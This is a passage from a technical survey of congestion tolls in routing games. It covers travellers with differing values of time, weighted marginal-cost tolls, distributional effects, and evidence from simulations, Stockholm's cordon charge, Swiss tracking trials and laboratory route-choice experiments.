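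v·ℓ(f) + V·ℓ'(f).

The term v·ℓ(f) is the newcomer's own cost, and V·ℓ'(f) is the cost the newcomer adds for everyone else on the road. The toll for the weighted objective is therefore V·ℓ'(f), in money. As in the earlier proof, each traveller's route at the optimum minimises the sum of v·ℓ + V·ℓ' over its roads. This sum is the traveller's total cost under the toll, counting both time and money, so the optimal flow is a Nash flow.

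A traveller's toll does not depend on their own value of time. A surgeon and a pensioner who join the same road slow the others equally, so they pay the same. Bodas, Ganesh and Manjunath (2021), in *Pigouvian Tolls and Welfare Optimality with Parallel Servers and Heterogeneous Customers*, prove this for people who choose between parallel queues, and note that it depends on each person adding the same load. A lorry would have to pay more than a car if it slowed others more.

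The traffic theorist Stella Dafermos had already studied populations with such differences. In *The Traffic Assignment Problem for Multiclass-User Transportation Networks* (1972), she let each class of user have its own costs and add to the costs of other classes in its own way. In *Toll Patterns for Multiclass-User Transportation Networks* (1973), she looked for tolls that turn the optimal flow into a Nash flow. An authority that charges per route instead of per road has some freedom in setting the tolls, which it could use to leave each traveller's personal cost as it was before the toll.

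Yang and Huang (2004), in *The multi-class, multi-criteria traffic network equilibrium and systems optimum problem*, studied classes of travellers that differ only in their value of time. They showed that if the number of trips is fixed, one toll per road can support the optimal flow, whether the optimum is measured in minutes or money.

*Bi-Criteria System Optimum Traffic Assignment in Networks With Continuous Value of Time* (Wang and Huang, 2013) gives the weighted toll as f·ℓ' multiplied by the average value of time of the road's users. An ordinary marginal-cost toll multiplies f·ℓ' by the same scale κ on every road. The weighted toll's multiplier is higher on roads whose users value time more, so two roads with the same latency function and flow may need different tolls. The authority therefore has to know who uses each road, as well as its latency function and flow, to compute the toll.

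### Who gets the quick road

Suppose half of the travellers on Pigou's two roads have v = 1 and half have v = 3. Total latency is lowest, at 0.75, when half of the traffic uses each road, whoever those travellers are. The money cost depends on who they are:

- If the travellers with v = 3 take the narrow road, C is 3 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 1.25.
- If the travellers with v = 1 take it, C is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1.75.

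The cheaper split also has the lowest C of any flow. On the narrow road it gives V = 1.5 and ℓ' = 1, so the toll is 1.5. For a traveller with v = 3, the narrow road costs 1.5 in time and 1.5 in toll, which equals the cost of 3 on the wide road. For a traveller with v = 1, the narrow road would cost 2 and the wide road costs 1, so nobody gains by switching.

A toll that is the same for everyone cannot produce the costlier split. If the time saved on the narrow road is worth the toll to someone with v = 1, it is worth more than the toll to everyone with v = 3. The fixed tolls that Fleischer and colleagues compute by linear programming therefore also lead to the cheaper split here.

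Personal tolls of v·f·ℓ' do not have this advantage. They charge each traveller on the narrow road 1/2 in time units, which is 0.5 in money for those with v = 1 and 1.5 for those with v = 3. Everybody is then indifferent between the roads, so traffic could settle into either split. The authority would minimize total latency but might leave those with v = 3, who value time more, on the slow road.

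### When the two objectives conflict

With a different mix of travellers, the two objectives require different amounts of traffic on each road. Suppose a quarter of the travellers have v = 3 and the rest have v = 1. The narrow road has room for all the travellers with v = 3, but the two objectives differ in how many of the others should join them. Each one who joins saves some travel time but delays people whose time is worth three times as much.

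| Aim | Flow on the narrow road | Toll | Total latency | Money cost C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest minutes | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| A compromise | 3/8 | 0.625 | 0.766 | 0.953 |
| Least money | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.813 | 0.938 |

To minimize the money cost C, the authority reserves the narrow road for travellers with v = 3. Total latency is then 8 per cent above its minimum. If it minimizes total latency instead, C is 7 per cent above its minimum. Either choice is far better than no toll, which gives a total latency of 1 and a C of 1.5.

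Guo and Yang call a flow a Pareto optimum if no other flow lowers total latency or total money cost without raising the other. They prove that when the number of trips is fixed, positive tolls that are the same for everyone can support every such flow on any network. They also bound the conflict between the two totals by showing a limit on the product of two maximum deviations, that of money cost when total latency is lowest and that of total latency when money cost is lowest. This limit depends only on the distribution of values of time, not on the network.

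### Balanced tolls that are not optimal

The proof that marginal-cost tolls minimize total latency relied on f·ℓ(f) being convex. When travellers value time differently, the total cost in money is not convex, even on a road with latency ℓ(f) = f.

Suppose such a road carries x units of traffic with v = 1 and y units with v = 3. Its money cost, (x + 3y)(x + y), is not convex. The cost is 15 × 5 = 75 when x = 0 and y = 5, and 9 × 7 = 63 when x = 6 and y = 1, for an average of 69. If the cost were convex, it would be at most 69 at the midpoint, x = 3 and y = 3, but it is 12 × 6 = 72.

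Now let two identical roads of this kind carry six units of each type between them. If each road carries three units of each type, V is 12 on both roads, so both have a toll of 12. The roads are equally fast and equally expensive, so nobody wants to switch and the first-order conditions hold. The money cost is 144. But if one road carries five units with v = 3, and the other carries everyone else, it falls to 138:

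| | Travel time | Toll | Cost if v = 1 | Cost if v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick road | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| Slow road | 7 | 9 | 16 | 30 |

This is also a Nash flow, and it is optimal. The authority should therefore make one road quicker than the other, even though the roads are identical. Total latency rises from 72 to 74.

Clark, Sumalee and colleagues (2009), in *On the existence and uniqueness of first best tolls in networks*, prove that the money cost is never convex when values of time differ and travel times increase with flow. They also give an example in which a search can stop at a local optimum. Two roads take 15 and 10 minutes when empty, and each extra vehicle adds a tenth of a minute. One class of travellers values time twice as much as the other. In both solutions they found, the class that values time more takes whichever road is quicker with traffic on it. This is the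 road that takes 10 minutes when empty in the better solution, and the one that takes 15 in the other. Small changes to the tolls do not lead from one solution to the other.

This matters in practice because British guidance from 2007 recommended a benchmark measured in money and suggested finding its tolls by repeated adjustment. Clark and colleagues warn that such a procedure may not reach the best solution. For parallel queues, Bodas and colleagues show that the people most sensitive to delay should get the quickest queue, the next most sensitive the second quickest, and so on. This ordering does not determine which queue should be the quickest, and they leave open whether an efficient method exists.

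The difficulty lies in finding the right tolls. Once the authority has fixed them, every Nash flow has the same money cost, as Guo and Yang show. With fixed tolls of 15 and 9, traffic on the two identical roads can settle only at the optimum. If the tolls instead changed with V, traffic could remain at the even mix.

### Altruism that depends on whose minutes they are

We can translate the weighted toll into altruism as before. A traveller with value of time v perceives a toll of V·ℓ' as (V/v)·ℓ' in time, so the cost of the road is

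ℓ + (V/v)·ℓ'.

V is the sum of the values of time of everyone on the road, so V/v weights each person's minute by its value relative to the traveller's own. A traveller with v = 1 counts a minute of delay to someone with v = 3 as three of their own minutes, and that person in turn counts a minute of the first traveller's delay as a third of their own. Measured in money, both are full altruists, because they give a dollar's worth of other people's time the same weight as a dollar's worth of their own.

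Measured in minutes, the altruism level α is the average value of time on the road divided by v, which varies from road to road. At the optimum of the two identical roads, it is:

| | α if v = 1 | α if v = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick road | 3 | 1 |
| Slow road | 1.29 | 0.43 |

The theorems about altruists do not apply to this toll, because they concern total latency and assume each traveller has the same α on every road. An authority that wants to minimize money cost may also have to allow some travellers an α above 1.

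### If the revenue is lost

So far, we have treated tolls as a transfer. If the revenue is wasted or used up in collecting the toll, travellers lose the toll as well as their time.

*How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) studies this case for identical travellers. According to the summary by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, marginal-cost tolls then bring no improvement in a large class of networks, including all those with affine latencies.

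With latency af + b and s = 1, the toll cannot lower a traveller's combined cost, at least when all trips have the same origin and destination. A road costs 2af + b under the toll, which is the travel time it would have with twice as much traffic. Each traveller's combined cost is therefore the same as the travel time on an untolled network with double the demand, and extra traffic between the same two places never makes the untolled trip shorter. On Pigou's roads, the combined cost stays at 1. On a single road with latency f, it doubles, because the toll cannot change anyone's route.

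Other tolls can still lower the combined cost of travel time and tolls. In the Braess network with one unit of traffic, marginal-cost tolls leave everyone's combined cost at 2. A toll of 1/2 on the shortcut alone keeps everyone off it, so nobody pays and the cost falls to 3/2. But Cole and colleagues proved that, in general, even approximating the lowest combined cost that tolls can achieve is NP-hard.

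A toll whose revenue is lost is more likely to be worthwhile when travellers differ. The next table uses Pigou's roads again, with half of the travellers at v = 1, half at v = 3, and a fixed toll on the narrow road.

| Toll | Cost if v = 1 | Cost if v = 3 | Total cost if revenue is lost | Total cost if revenue is returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
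| 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 |

All three positive tolls produce the same traffic. If the authority returns the revenue, they are equally good. If the revenue is lost, a toll of 0.5 is best and still lowers the total cost by a quarter. Travellers with v = 3 gain because they pay 0.5 to save time they value at 1.5. If everyone had the same value of time, competition for the narrow road would remove any such gain. *Congestion tolls and consumer welfare* (1987) examines when a higher charge raises the total surplus of travellers who value time differently.

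### Who gains and who loses

Before any refund, travellers with v = 1 gain nothing from these tolls. In more varied populations, some travellers lose, and not necessarily those with the lowest value of time.

Verhoef and Small (2003), in *Product Differentiation on Roads*, model two parallel roads that lead into a shared one. Travellers' values of time vary continuously, based on a survey of Dutch rush-hour drivers, and people may choose not to travel. One policy they study tolls only one of the parallel roads, as with the express lanes on some Californian motorways. They find that this can benefit the people who care least about speed and those who care most, and hurt those in between.

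Tolling one of two neighbouring roads pushes traffic onto the free one and slows it down. A traveller who stays on the free road loses v times the extra delay, which grows with v. A traveller who pays the toll loses the toll minus v times the time saved, which shrinks as v grows. The largest loss therefore falls on the traveller in the middle, who is indifferent between the roads.

Verhoef and Small find that setting the best toll on every road favours people with high values of time. Those with low values may pay a toll and still travel more slowly than before. For example, on the two identical roads, everyone's trip takes 6 without tolls. At the money optimum, travellers with v = 1 crowd onto the slow road, where the trip takes 7 and the toll is 9.

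Tolling only part of the network is more egalitarian, but Verhoef and Small find that it is much better to toll most of the capacity and leave a small part free than to toll only a small part. In a 1999 version of the paper, they called the free part "Lemon Lanes", in contrast to "Lexus Lanes", the critics' term for express lanes with high tolls. They warn against equating a low value of time with a low income, because the two are far from perfectly correlated.

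An analyst who ignores differences in travellers' value of time can badly misjudge a toll's benefit. In Verhoef and Small's base case, a model that gives everyone the same value of time underestimates the benefit of tolling one of the parallel roads by a factor of nine. This is because it leaves out the gain from sorting people onto a fast road and a slow one.

The result changes if congestion is a queue. In the bottleneck model, travellers pass a point of limited capacity and choose when to leave home, so a toll that varies over time can replace the queue. *Congestion tolling in the bottleneck model with heterogeneous values of time* (Van den Berg and Verhoef, 2011) uses this model. If everyone is alike, the best toll leaves each traveller's combined cost of time and money unchanged. If values of time differ, people with low values lose and people with high values gain. More variation in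 these values also reduces the toll's overall benefit and makes a single tolled lane less effective relative to the best toll. Models like Verhoef and Small's give the opposite result for such a lane. An authority therefore needs to know what kind of congestion it has to judge whether differences between travellers strengthen the case for a tolled lane.

#### Refunds

The effect on each group also depends on how the revenue is used. On Pigou's roads, with half of the travellers at v = 1 and half at v = 3, a toll of 0.5 raises 0.25 per traveller. Refunding this equally lowers the cost from 1 to 0.75 for those with v = 1 and from 3 to 1.75 for those with v = 3. With a toll of 1.5 and a refund of 0.75, the costs are 0.25 and 2.25. The traffic is the same in both cases, but the higher toll shifts part of the gain to people with a low value of time.

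Suppose all trips have the same origin and destination, and their number is fixed. If a toll reduces total latency and the revenue is refunded equally, every traveller gains, whatever their value of time. A traveller who picked a route at random, in proportion to the traffic on each route, would on average pay a toll equal to the refund and have a shorter trip than the one everyone took before the toll. The route the traveller actually prefers is at least as good for them as this random choice.

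The condition concerns minutes, so a toll can lower the total money cost and still fail it. On the two identical roads, the optimal tolls of 15 and 9 raise 11.5 per traveller. After an equal refund, travellers with v = 1 bear a cost of 4.5 instead of 6, while those with v = 3, who value time more, are slightly worse off at 18.5 instead of 18. The total money cost falls, but total latency rises. A larger refund for the travellers with v = 3 would offset their loss, but the authority would have to know who they are.

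An authority that can pay only equal refunds thus has a reason to watch total latency even if it aims to minimize money cost. With several origins and destinations, the argument applies to each type of trip separately. The average travel time for that type of trip must fall, and its travellers as a group must get back the tolls they paid.

### Travellers who may stay at home

If people can cancel their trips, a toll affects how many travel as well as which routes they take. The objective must then include the benefit of the trips. Any refund must also go to people who stay home, because a refund paid only to travellers would offset part of the toll.

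In the simplest case, people value trips differently but weigh time against money in the same way. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* covers this case on networks with several destinations, one of which can stand for staying at home. Each person has a separate value for each destination, and the objective is the total value of the trips minus total latency. The paper proves that if f·ℓ(f) is convex on every road, finding the optimum is a convex problem and marginal-cost tolls support that optimum.

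Suppose nine units of traffic choose between two destinations, one reached by a road with latency 6f + 33 and the other by a road with latency 4f. People's values for each destination are spread evenly from 0 to 3. Without tolls, only half a unit takes the first road, and total latency is 307. The optimum sends two units that way, which lowers total latency to 286. Tolls of 12 on the first road and 28 on the second achieve this. Latency plus toll is then only 1 higher on the first road, whereas latency alone was 2 higher without tolls, so everyone who prefers its destination by more than 1 now goes there. Where a road or landing site has a hard limit on traffic, the authority must also charge for the scarce space.

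When people also differ in their value of time, the toll for the money objective still has the form V·ℓ' on each road, and a person travels if the trip is worth more to them than their time and the toll combined. Clark and colleagues derive this for several classes of travellers, and Wang and Huang for a continuous range of values, but local optima remain a problem.

When the objective is measured in minutes, optimal fixed tolls exist if the number of trips is fixed, but they may not exist if people can stay at home. Clark and colleagues prove this for an authority that measures both the benefits of trips and delay in minutes. If every road slows down as traffic grows, no set of tolls that is the same for everyone supports the optimum, unless everyone who travels at the optimum has the highest value of time.

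On a single road, the toll cannot change anyone's route, so it affects only who travels. People make the right decision if the toll feels to them like the f·ℓ' minutes of delay they cause, so it would have to be v·f·ℓ', which differs from person to person. When trips are fixed, however, the toll only has to sort people between routes.

The loss from charging everyone on a road the same toll can be modest. In one example by Clark and colleagues, a road takes 12 minutes when empty and a tenth of a minute longer for each unit of traffic, and its users have v = 1 or v = 2. At the optimum, each traveller delays the others by about 2.85 minutes in total, so the correct tolls are 2.85 for one class and 5.7 for the other. The best single toll is 4.27, which achieves 91 per cent of the largest possible gain. In another example, with five roads and two types of trip, the best single tolls achieve 94.5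 per cent. Clark and colleagues found these tolls by direct search, which is practical only on small networks. They give no general bound on the loss.

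## What simulations, experiments and road-pricing data add

The examples in which a toll makes traffic worse use small networks designed for the purpose. Simulations on models of real roads give a better idea of how much time selfish routing wastes in practice, and how much of that time an imperfect toll recovers. But simulated drivers respond to tolls as the model prescribes, so only data on real travellers can show whether they do the same.

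### Tolls on models of real road networks

Sharon, Boyles and colleagues (2019), in *Marginal Cost Pricing with a Fixed Error Factor in Traffic Networks*, simulated an authority whose marginal-cost tolls are all wrong by the same factor, for example because it has misjudged the value of time. They used six standard models of American road networks. All travellers have the same price sensitivity, so the error factor is κs. Travel times follow a US Bureau of Public Roads formula, t·(1 + 0.15·(f/c)⁴), where t is the travel time on the empty road, f is the traffic flow and c is the road's capacity.

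The table shows the percentage by which total latency exceeds the optimum. In the last column, the toll is so large that drivers choose the route with the lowest toll, regardless of travel time.

| Network | Links | No toll | Half the correct toll | Double the correct toll | Toll outweighs time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaheim | 914 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Chicago, simplified | 2,950 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.3 |
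| Eastern Massachusetts | 258 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Philadelphia | 40,003 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Sioux Falls | 76 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chicago region | 39,018 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 19.6 |

For polynomials of degree 4, the worst-case excess is 115 per cent without a toll and 13 per cent with half the correct toll. On these networks, the excess is at most 5.4 per cent without a toll and 0.4 per cent with half the correct toll. Half the correct toll achieves about 90 per cent or more of the possible saving on every network, and double the correct toll achieves at least 85 per cent.

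Extremely large tolls do worse than no toll on four of the six networks, by 15 per cent in Eastern Massachusetts. With this latency formula, the marginal-cost toll is four times the delay caused by congestion, so drivers who care only about tolls make long detours over empty roads.

### Why selfish routing is often nearly optimal

*When is selfish routing bad?* (Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues, 2017) explains part of the gap between these figures and the worst cases. It proves that with polynomial latency functions, the ratio of selfish to optimal total latency tends to 1 on any network as traffic becomes very light or very heavy.

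On Pigou's roads, for example, everyone should take the narrow road when there is up to half a unit of traffic, and selfish drivers do so anyway. The ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the lowest possible total peaks at 4/3 with one unit of traffic. It falls to 1.14 with two units and 1.03 with ten, because most drivers have to use the wide road whatever the authority does.

On roads that follow the Bureau's formula, the empty-road time is negligible in heavy traffic. Every road's marginal cost is then about five times its travel time, so selfish drivers, full altruists and everyone in between rank routes the same way, and differences in price sensitivity hardly matter. Large losses therefore occur only in intermediate traffic, as did the harm from the toll in the Braess network with a long road.

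The result depends on the form of the latency functions. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also construct three parallel roads with smooth, convex latencies on which the ratio stays above a fixed number greater than 1 at every level of traffic. The growth rates of these latencies oscillate at every scale, which is hard to imagine on a real road.

Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues find that selfish routing in Sioux Falls is exactly optimal up to about 37,000 trips an hour. At the usual demand of about 360,000, total travel time is 0.5 per cent above the optimum. Sharon and colleagues obtain 4.0 per cent for almost the same demand. One possible reason for the difference is that Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues allow only five routes for each origin and destination, which restricts the planner as well as the drivers. They also cite a study of commuting students in Singapore, which estimated an upper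 limit of between 1.11 and 1.22 for the ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the optimum.

On such networks, a toll can save only a few per cent of travel time by rerouting travellers. That saving may still be worthwhile in a large city, but it leaves little room for error if the toll is expensive to collect.

### Simulated drivers who differ

In 2025, Rosseau, Turrini and colleagues, in *Scaling Marginal Cost Tolling to Address Heterogeneity under Imperfect Information*, simulated marginal-cost tolls for mixed populations. Each driver gives a weight η to money and 1 − η to time, so the price sensitivity s is η/(1 − η). The authority charges

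ℓ + f·ℓ'/μ

on each road and can adjust only μ. This is the earlier two-part toll with κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 1/μ, so each driver behaves like an altruist with α = η/μ.

The simulations on Pigou's roads used 1,000 drivers, with η drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or from normal distributions around 0.5. The best μ was 0.5, the mean of η, though a wide range of other values also reduced total latency considerably. For a given μ, more variation between drivers generally made the result worse. The theory of the pivotal traveller explains why 0.5 is best. These distributions are symmetric, so 0.5 is also the median of η, and the toll at μ = 0.5 gives the median driver α = 1.

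Rosseau and colleagues also tested Braess networks of six sizes, with 4,200 drivers and η spread evenly from 0 to 1. With μ = 2.5, five times the mean, total latency was at most 1.12 times the optimum, compared with about 1.33 without tolls. A calculation for the smallest network, where α ranges from 0 to 0.4, also gives a ratio of 1.12, with the 61 per cent of drivers with the lowest α taking the shortcut and the rest avoiding it. Even very large tolls did well because they push drivers onto the roads that the optimal flow uses, but Rosseau and colleagues warn that this is peculiar to the structure of these networks.

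The Sioux Falls simulation based η on the distribution of US personal incomes, with richer drivers less sensitive to tolls. The best μ was again about 0.5, the mean, but higher and lower values still improved considerably on no toll.

#### Are small tolls enough?

Raising μ shrinks only the term f·ℓ'/μ, and drivers still pay the term ℓ in full, so tolls fall by less than the five-fold reduction that Rosseau and colleagues describe for μ = 2.5. On Pigou's roads with η spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average toll falls by about 16 per cent, from 1.25 at μ = 0.5 to 1.05 at μ = 2.5. The authority cannot simply drop ℓ, because that term keeps α at or below 1/μ for drivers who care almost entirely about money.

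The finding that a weak incentive captures much of the gain does not depend on this, because Sharon and colleagues simulated half the correct toll by halving the amount charged.

#### Finding the toll scale by trial

An authority that cannot measure price sensitivities can try several values of the toll scale μ and observe total travel time. Each trial is slow because traffic has to settle into a new pattern. Rosseau and colleagues propose either starting with a large μ and lowering it gradually, or using Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation fits a curve to the totals observed so far, estimates the curve's uncertainty at each untried value, and next tries the value with the largest expected improvement.

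If everyone is equally sensitive, gradual adjustment is safe, since total latency never rises on the way to the correct toll. With mixed sensitivities, it can stop too early. Suppose two towns each have a pair of Pigou roads, and one town has twice the traffic and a narrow road with twice the capacity. Drivers there have s = 0.1, and drivers in the smaller town have s = 10. Under a plain marginal-cost toll, the combined total latency is:

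| Toll scale κ | Total latency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 2.49 |

An authority that raises tolls until traffic stops improving would settle near κ = 0.1 and miss the much better result at 10. Bayesian optimisation can avoid this because it also tests distant values.

#### Queues and changing traffic

Both studies mostly assume that a road's travel time depends only on its own flow. Sharon and colleagues added simulations in which queues form, spill back onto other roads and dissolve over time. They modelled Sioux Falls, downtown Austin and uptown San Antonio, with up to 223,000 trips in three hours, and drew each driver's value of time from the US income distribution. Marginal-cost tolls have no simple formula in such a model, so the team set each road's toll in proportion to its current delay.

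Their theorems do not apply here, but total travel time still fell as tolls rose to a certain level, then increased as tolls rose further. This is some evidence that moderate tolls help mixed populations under realistic congestion, though three networks are too few to show how often a toll does harm.

### How widely values of time differ

The guarantees for parallel roads depend on S_L/S_U, the lowest sensitivity divided by the highest. This ratio equals the lowest value of time divided by the highest. Average values of time for different trip purposes in the 2001 Stockholm survey gave a ratio of 0.058, but individual values of time vary much more than these averages.

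*Estimating welfare effects of congestion charges in real world settings* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2012) uses a model of Stockholm drivers estimated from survey answers and observed travel. *Pigovian Transport Pricing in Practice* (Hintermann, Schoeman and colleagues, 2026) estimates values of time from the trips of Swiss travellers tracked by phone.

| Drivers | Lowest value per hour | Highest value per hour | S_L/S_U |
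|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, flexible commuting and other trips | €1.6 | €82.5 | 0.019 |
| Stockholm, fixed working hours and school | €0.6 | €77.2 | 0.008 |
| Stockholm, business | €1.6 | €100 | 0.016 |
| Switzerland, car trips | CHF 1.77 | CHF 113.40 | 0.016 |

When the lowest price sensitivity is 0.016 times the highest, the geometric-mean toll keeps total latency within 1.2 times the optimum on parallel roads with affine latencies, provided every road carries traffic before the toll is introduced. If some roads may be empty, the worst case is about 2.5 times the optimum. The harmless toll guarantees at most 1.32 times the optimum, only slightly better than the 1.33 guaranteed without a toll.

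These extremes are the least reliable part of the estimates because they depend on the assumed shape of the distribution, and Börjesson and Kristoffersson capped values at €100. The median of CHF 6.34 is more informative for the Swiss drivers. Half of them lie between CHF 1.77 and the median, a range of less than four to one, and the other half lie between the median and CHF 113.40. Most of the spread therefore comes from people who value their time highly and hardly respond to tolls.

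Relying on the average value of time can also mislead an authority. The Swiss researchers priced delay at an official CHF 26 an hour, about four times the median they later estimated for driving. If that estimate is right, the congestion part of their charge gave the median driver an α of about 4. There is a similar gap in the Stockholm model, where the average value of time is about €12.4 an hour. To reproduce the predicted switch from cars to public transport with a single value, Börjesson and Kristoffersson had to use €4.8. The switch depends on travellers who are close to switching, and they value their time less than average.

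One person may also have several sensitivities. Hintermann and colleagues find that people would pay about CHF 10 to save an hour of driving, but CHF 37 for an hour on public transport and CHF 43 for an hour of walking. A single s, and hence a single α, may be adequate for choosing between two roads but not between a car and a train.

### Stockholm's cordon charge

Stockholm charges vehicles that enter or leave the inner city on weekdays between 6.30 am and 6.30 pm. In the scheme that Börjesson and Kristoffersson describe, the price is €1 to €2 depending on the time of day, with a daily maximum of €6. The charge is only loosely related to marginal cost, because it does not respond to actual traffic and a heavily congested bypass is free.

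Traffic across Stockholm's cordon fell by 22 per cent during the trial in 2006. Traffic on the free bypass did not change when the city introduced the charge, abolished it and brought it back, although in a routing game with a fixed number of trips we would expect many of the missing drivers to move there. The Stockholm data are therefore of little use for studying route choice, the only response in the basic theory.

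In the model, calibrated to traffic before and after the charge, drivers as a group gain €13 million a year even if none of the revenue is returned to them. Business travellers gain €20 million, while commuters with fixed hours lose €5 million and everyone else loses €2 million. An older model, which omits queues that spill back and uses one value of time for each trip purpose, gives a loss of €76 million.

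Börjesson and Kristoffersson test how much of the benefit depends on differences between drivers by considering a planned version that would also charge for the bypass. Drivers who pay this charge roughly break even if their values of time differ, but lose about €67 million a year if everyone has the same value of time, €4.8. They attribute the difference to sorting, since a charge leaves the road to people who value speed most.

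This comparison probably overstates the effect of sorting. The single value of time is less than half the average, so using it also puts a lower price on every minute saved. The comparison also keeps traffic and travel times the same in both cases, so it shows how differences between drivers affect the estimated benefit in money, but not whether they bring traffic closer to the flow with the least total latency.

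### Route choice in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments isolate route choice by making it people's only decision. In *A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll*, Hartman (2009) asked groups of 18 people to choose repeatedly between a highway and a bridge. The highway always took 20 minutes, and the bridge took 9 minutes plus one for each person on it. Each fictitious minute cost the subject 10 points, and 50 points were worth a dollar. Each group played 20 rounds without a toll, then 20 with a 60-point toll on the bridge.

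| | No toll | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted number on the bridge | 11 | 5 |
| Average number observed | 10.88 | 5.65 |
| Average travel time above the optimum | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with the lowest possible total time | 2% | 48.5% |

The toll thus removed about nine tenths of the waste. But even when the groups reached the predicted numbers, they usually moved away from them within the next few rounds, so the theory predicts averages better than single rounds.

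The rounds without a toll are also a weak test for altruism. An altruist would weigh their own travel time plus α times the delay they cause others, which is one minute for each other person on the bridge. If everyone had α = 0.2, only nine people would use the bridge. The average was 10.88, which rules out even modest altruism throughout the group, at least among people playing for points.

The experiment cannot rule out a minority of altruists. Seven of the 18 people take the highway in the selfish equilibrium, and all seven could be altruists without changing the number on the bridge. Altruistic drivers may likewise not show up in traffic counts on real roads, because selfish drivers fill the space that altruists leave.

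In this experiment Hartman set one exchange rate between minutes and money for everyone. Hartman's dissertation, *Essays on Congestion Economics*, adds two designs in which people value time differently. In one, subjects had to sit and wait after the experiment. The wait was longer if their simulated trips had taken longer, and they could shorten it by paying the toll. Results varied substantially between groups, probably because some groups contained more people who disliked waiting. In the other design, Hartman gave subjects different monetary costs of time. The more these costs differed, the steadier the number of people on each route became. This fits the theory, since at equilibrium everyone in a uniform population is indifferent between the routes, while most people in a mixed population clearly prefer one.

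### Charging people for the costs they cause

The trial by Hintermann and colleagues tested a charge on everyday travel. They invited 91,300 people in Swiss urban areas by letter and tracked the movements of 3,616 regular drivers with a phone app for eight weeks in late 2019 and early 2020. After four weeks, they divided the participants at random into three groups:

- 1,320 people received only summaries of their travel.
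- 1,120 also learned what their trips cost other people through congestion, pollution, accidents and climate damage.
- 1,176 received the same information and paid these costs out of a budget, which averaged CHF 144. They could keep what was left.

The charge varied by place, time and means of transport, so it was closer to a marginal-cost toll than Stockholm's charge was. It reduced the costs that participants imposed on others by 4.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.8 to 7.4 per cent). Congestion costs fell by 7 centimes per person per day, from about one franc.

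Participants drove less and used other means of transport more, but did not travel less overall. This shift accounts for 78 per cent of the total reduction, but only 30 per cent of the reduction in congestion costs. Participants also left earlier in the morning, and some may have changed routes, but the data do not separate these responses. Since the participants were a tiny part of Swiss traffic, the trial cannot show what happens when other drivers fill the space they leave, which is how tolls do harm in the Braess examples.

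The reduction was 11 per cent among rural residents and 4 per cent among urban residents. It was 6 per cent among German speakers and about zero among French speakers. These figures depend on the alternatives people have as well as on their price sensitivity, so they do not measure price sensitivity directly.

*Transport Pricing to Promote E-biking and Reduce Externalities* (Roth, Schwab and colleagues, 2025) reports a second Swiss trial, which tested a similar charge on 1,085 people with access to an e-bike, a car and public transport. The charge reduced the costs to others by 6.9 per cent.

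#### Altruism without a charge

The group that received only information provides some evidence of altruism in travel, because these people knew the harm they caused but had no financial reason to reduce it. Their costs to others fell by an average of about CHF 0.10 a day, compared with CHF 0.23 for those who also paid. The smaller effect was not statistically significant, and Hintermann and colleagues calculate that the trial had only an 18 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

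Participants who scored above the median for altruism in a questionnaire responded significantly to information alone. So people seem to differ in how much weight they give to the harm they cause others. But the questionnaire measured general values, not how much of their own time people would give up to save time for others.

The equivalence holds algebraically, but none of these studies tests whether tolls and altruism lead people to make the same choices. Such a test would require measuring each person's price sensitivity s and altruism level α, then comparing the routes of people who pay tolls at scale κ with those of untolled people for whom α = κs. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they knew of no systematic study of how altruism affects efficiency in real situations.

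The model assumes that a toll adds to a driver's existing altruism, so it could fail if charging drivers makes them less willing to hold back voluntarily. If the toll replaced that altruism, a toll set for selfish drivers would also be right for partly altruistic ones.

The Swiss trial shows no sign that any loss of goodwill from the charge outweighed the effect of its incentive. Adding the charge to the information produced a statistically significant further reduction in congestion costs. Total costs also fell by a further CHF 0.13 a day, but this narrowly missed significance. The charge could still have displaced some goodwill without these averages revealing it. To test for this, researchers could compare altruistic participants who paid the charge with equally altruistic ones who only received information, and check whether the charge reduced costs less among them than among everyone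 else.
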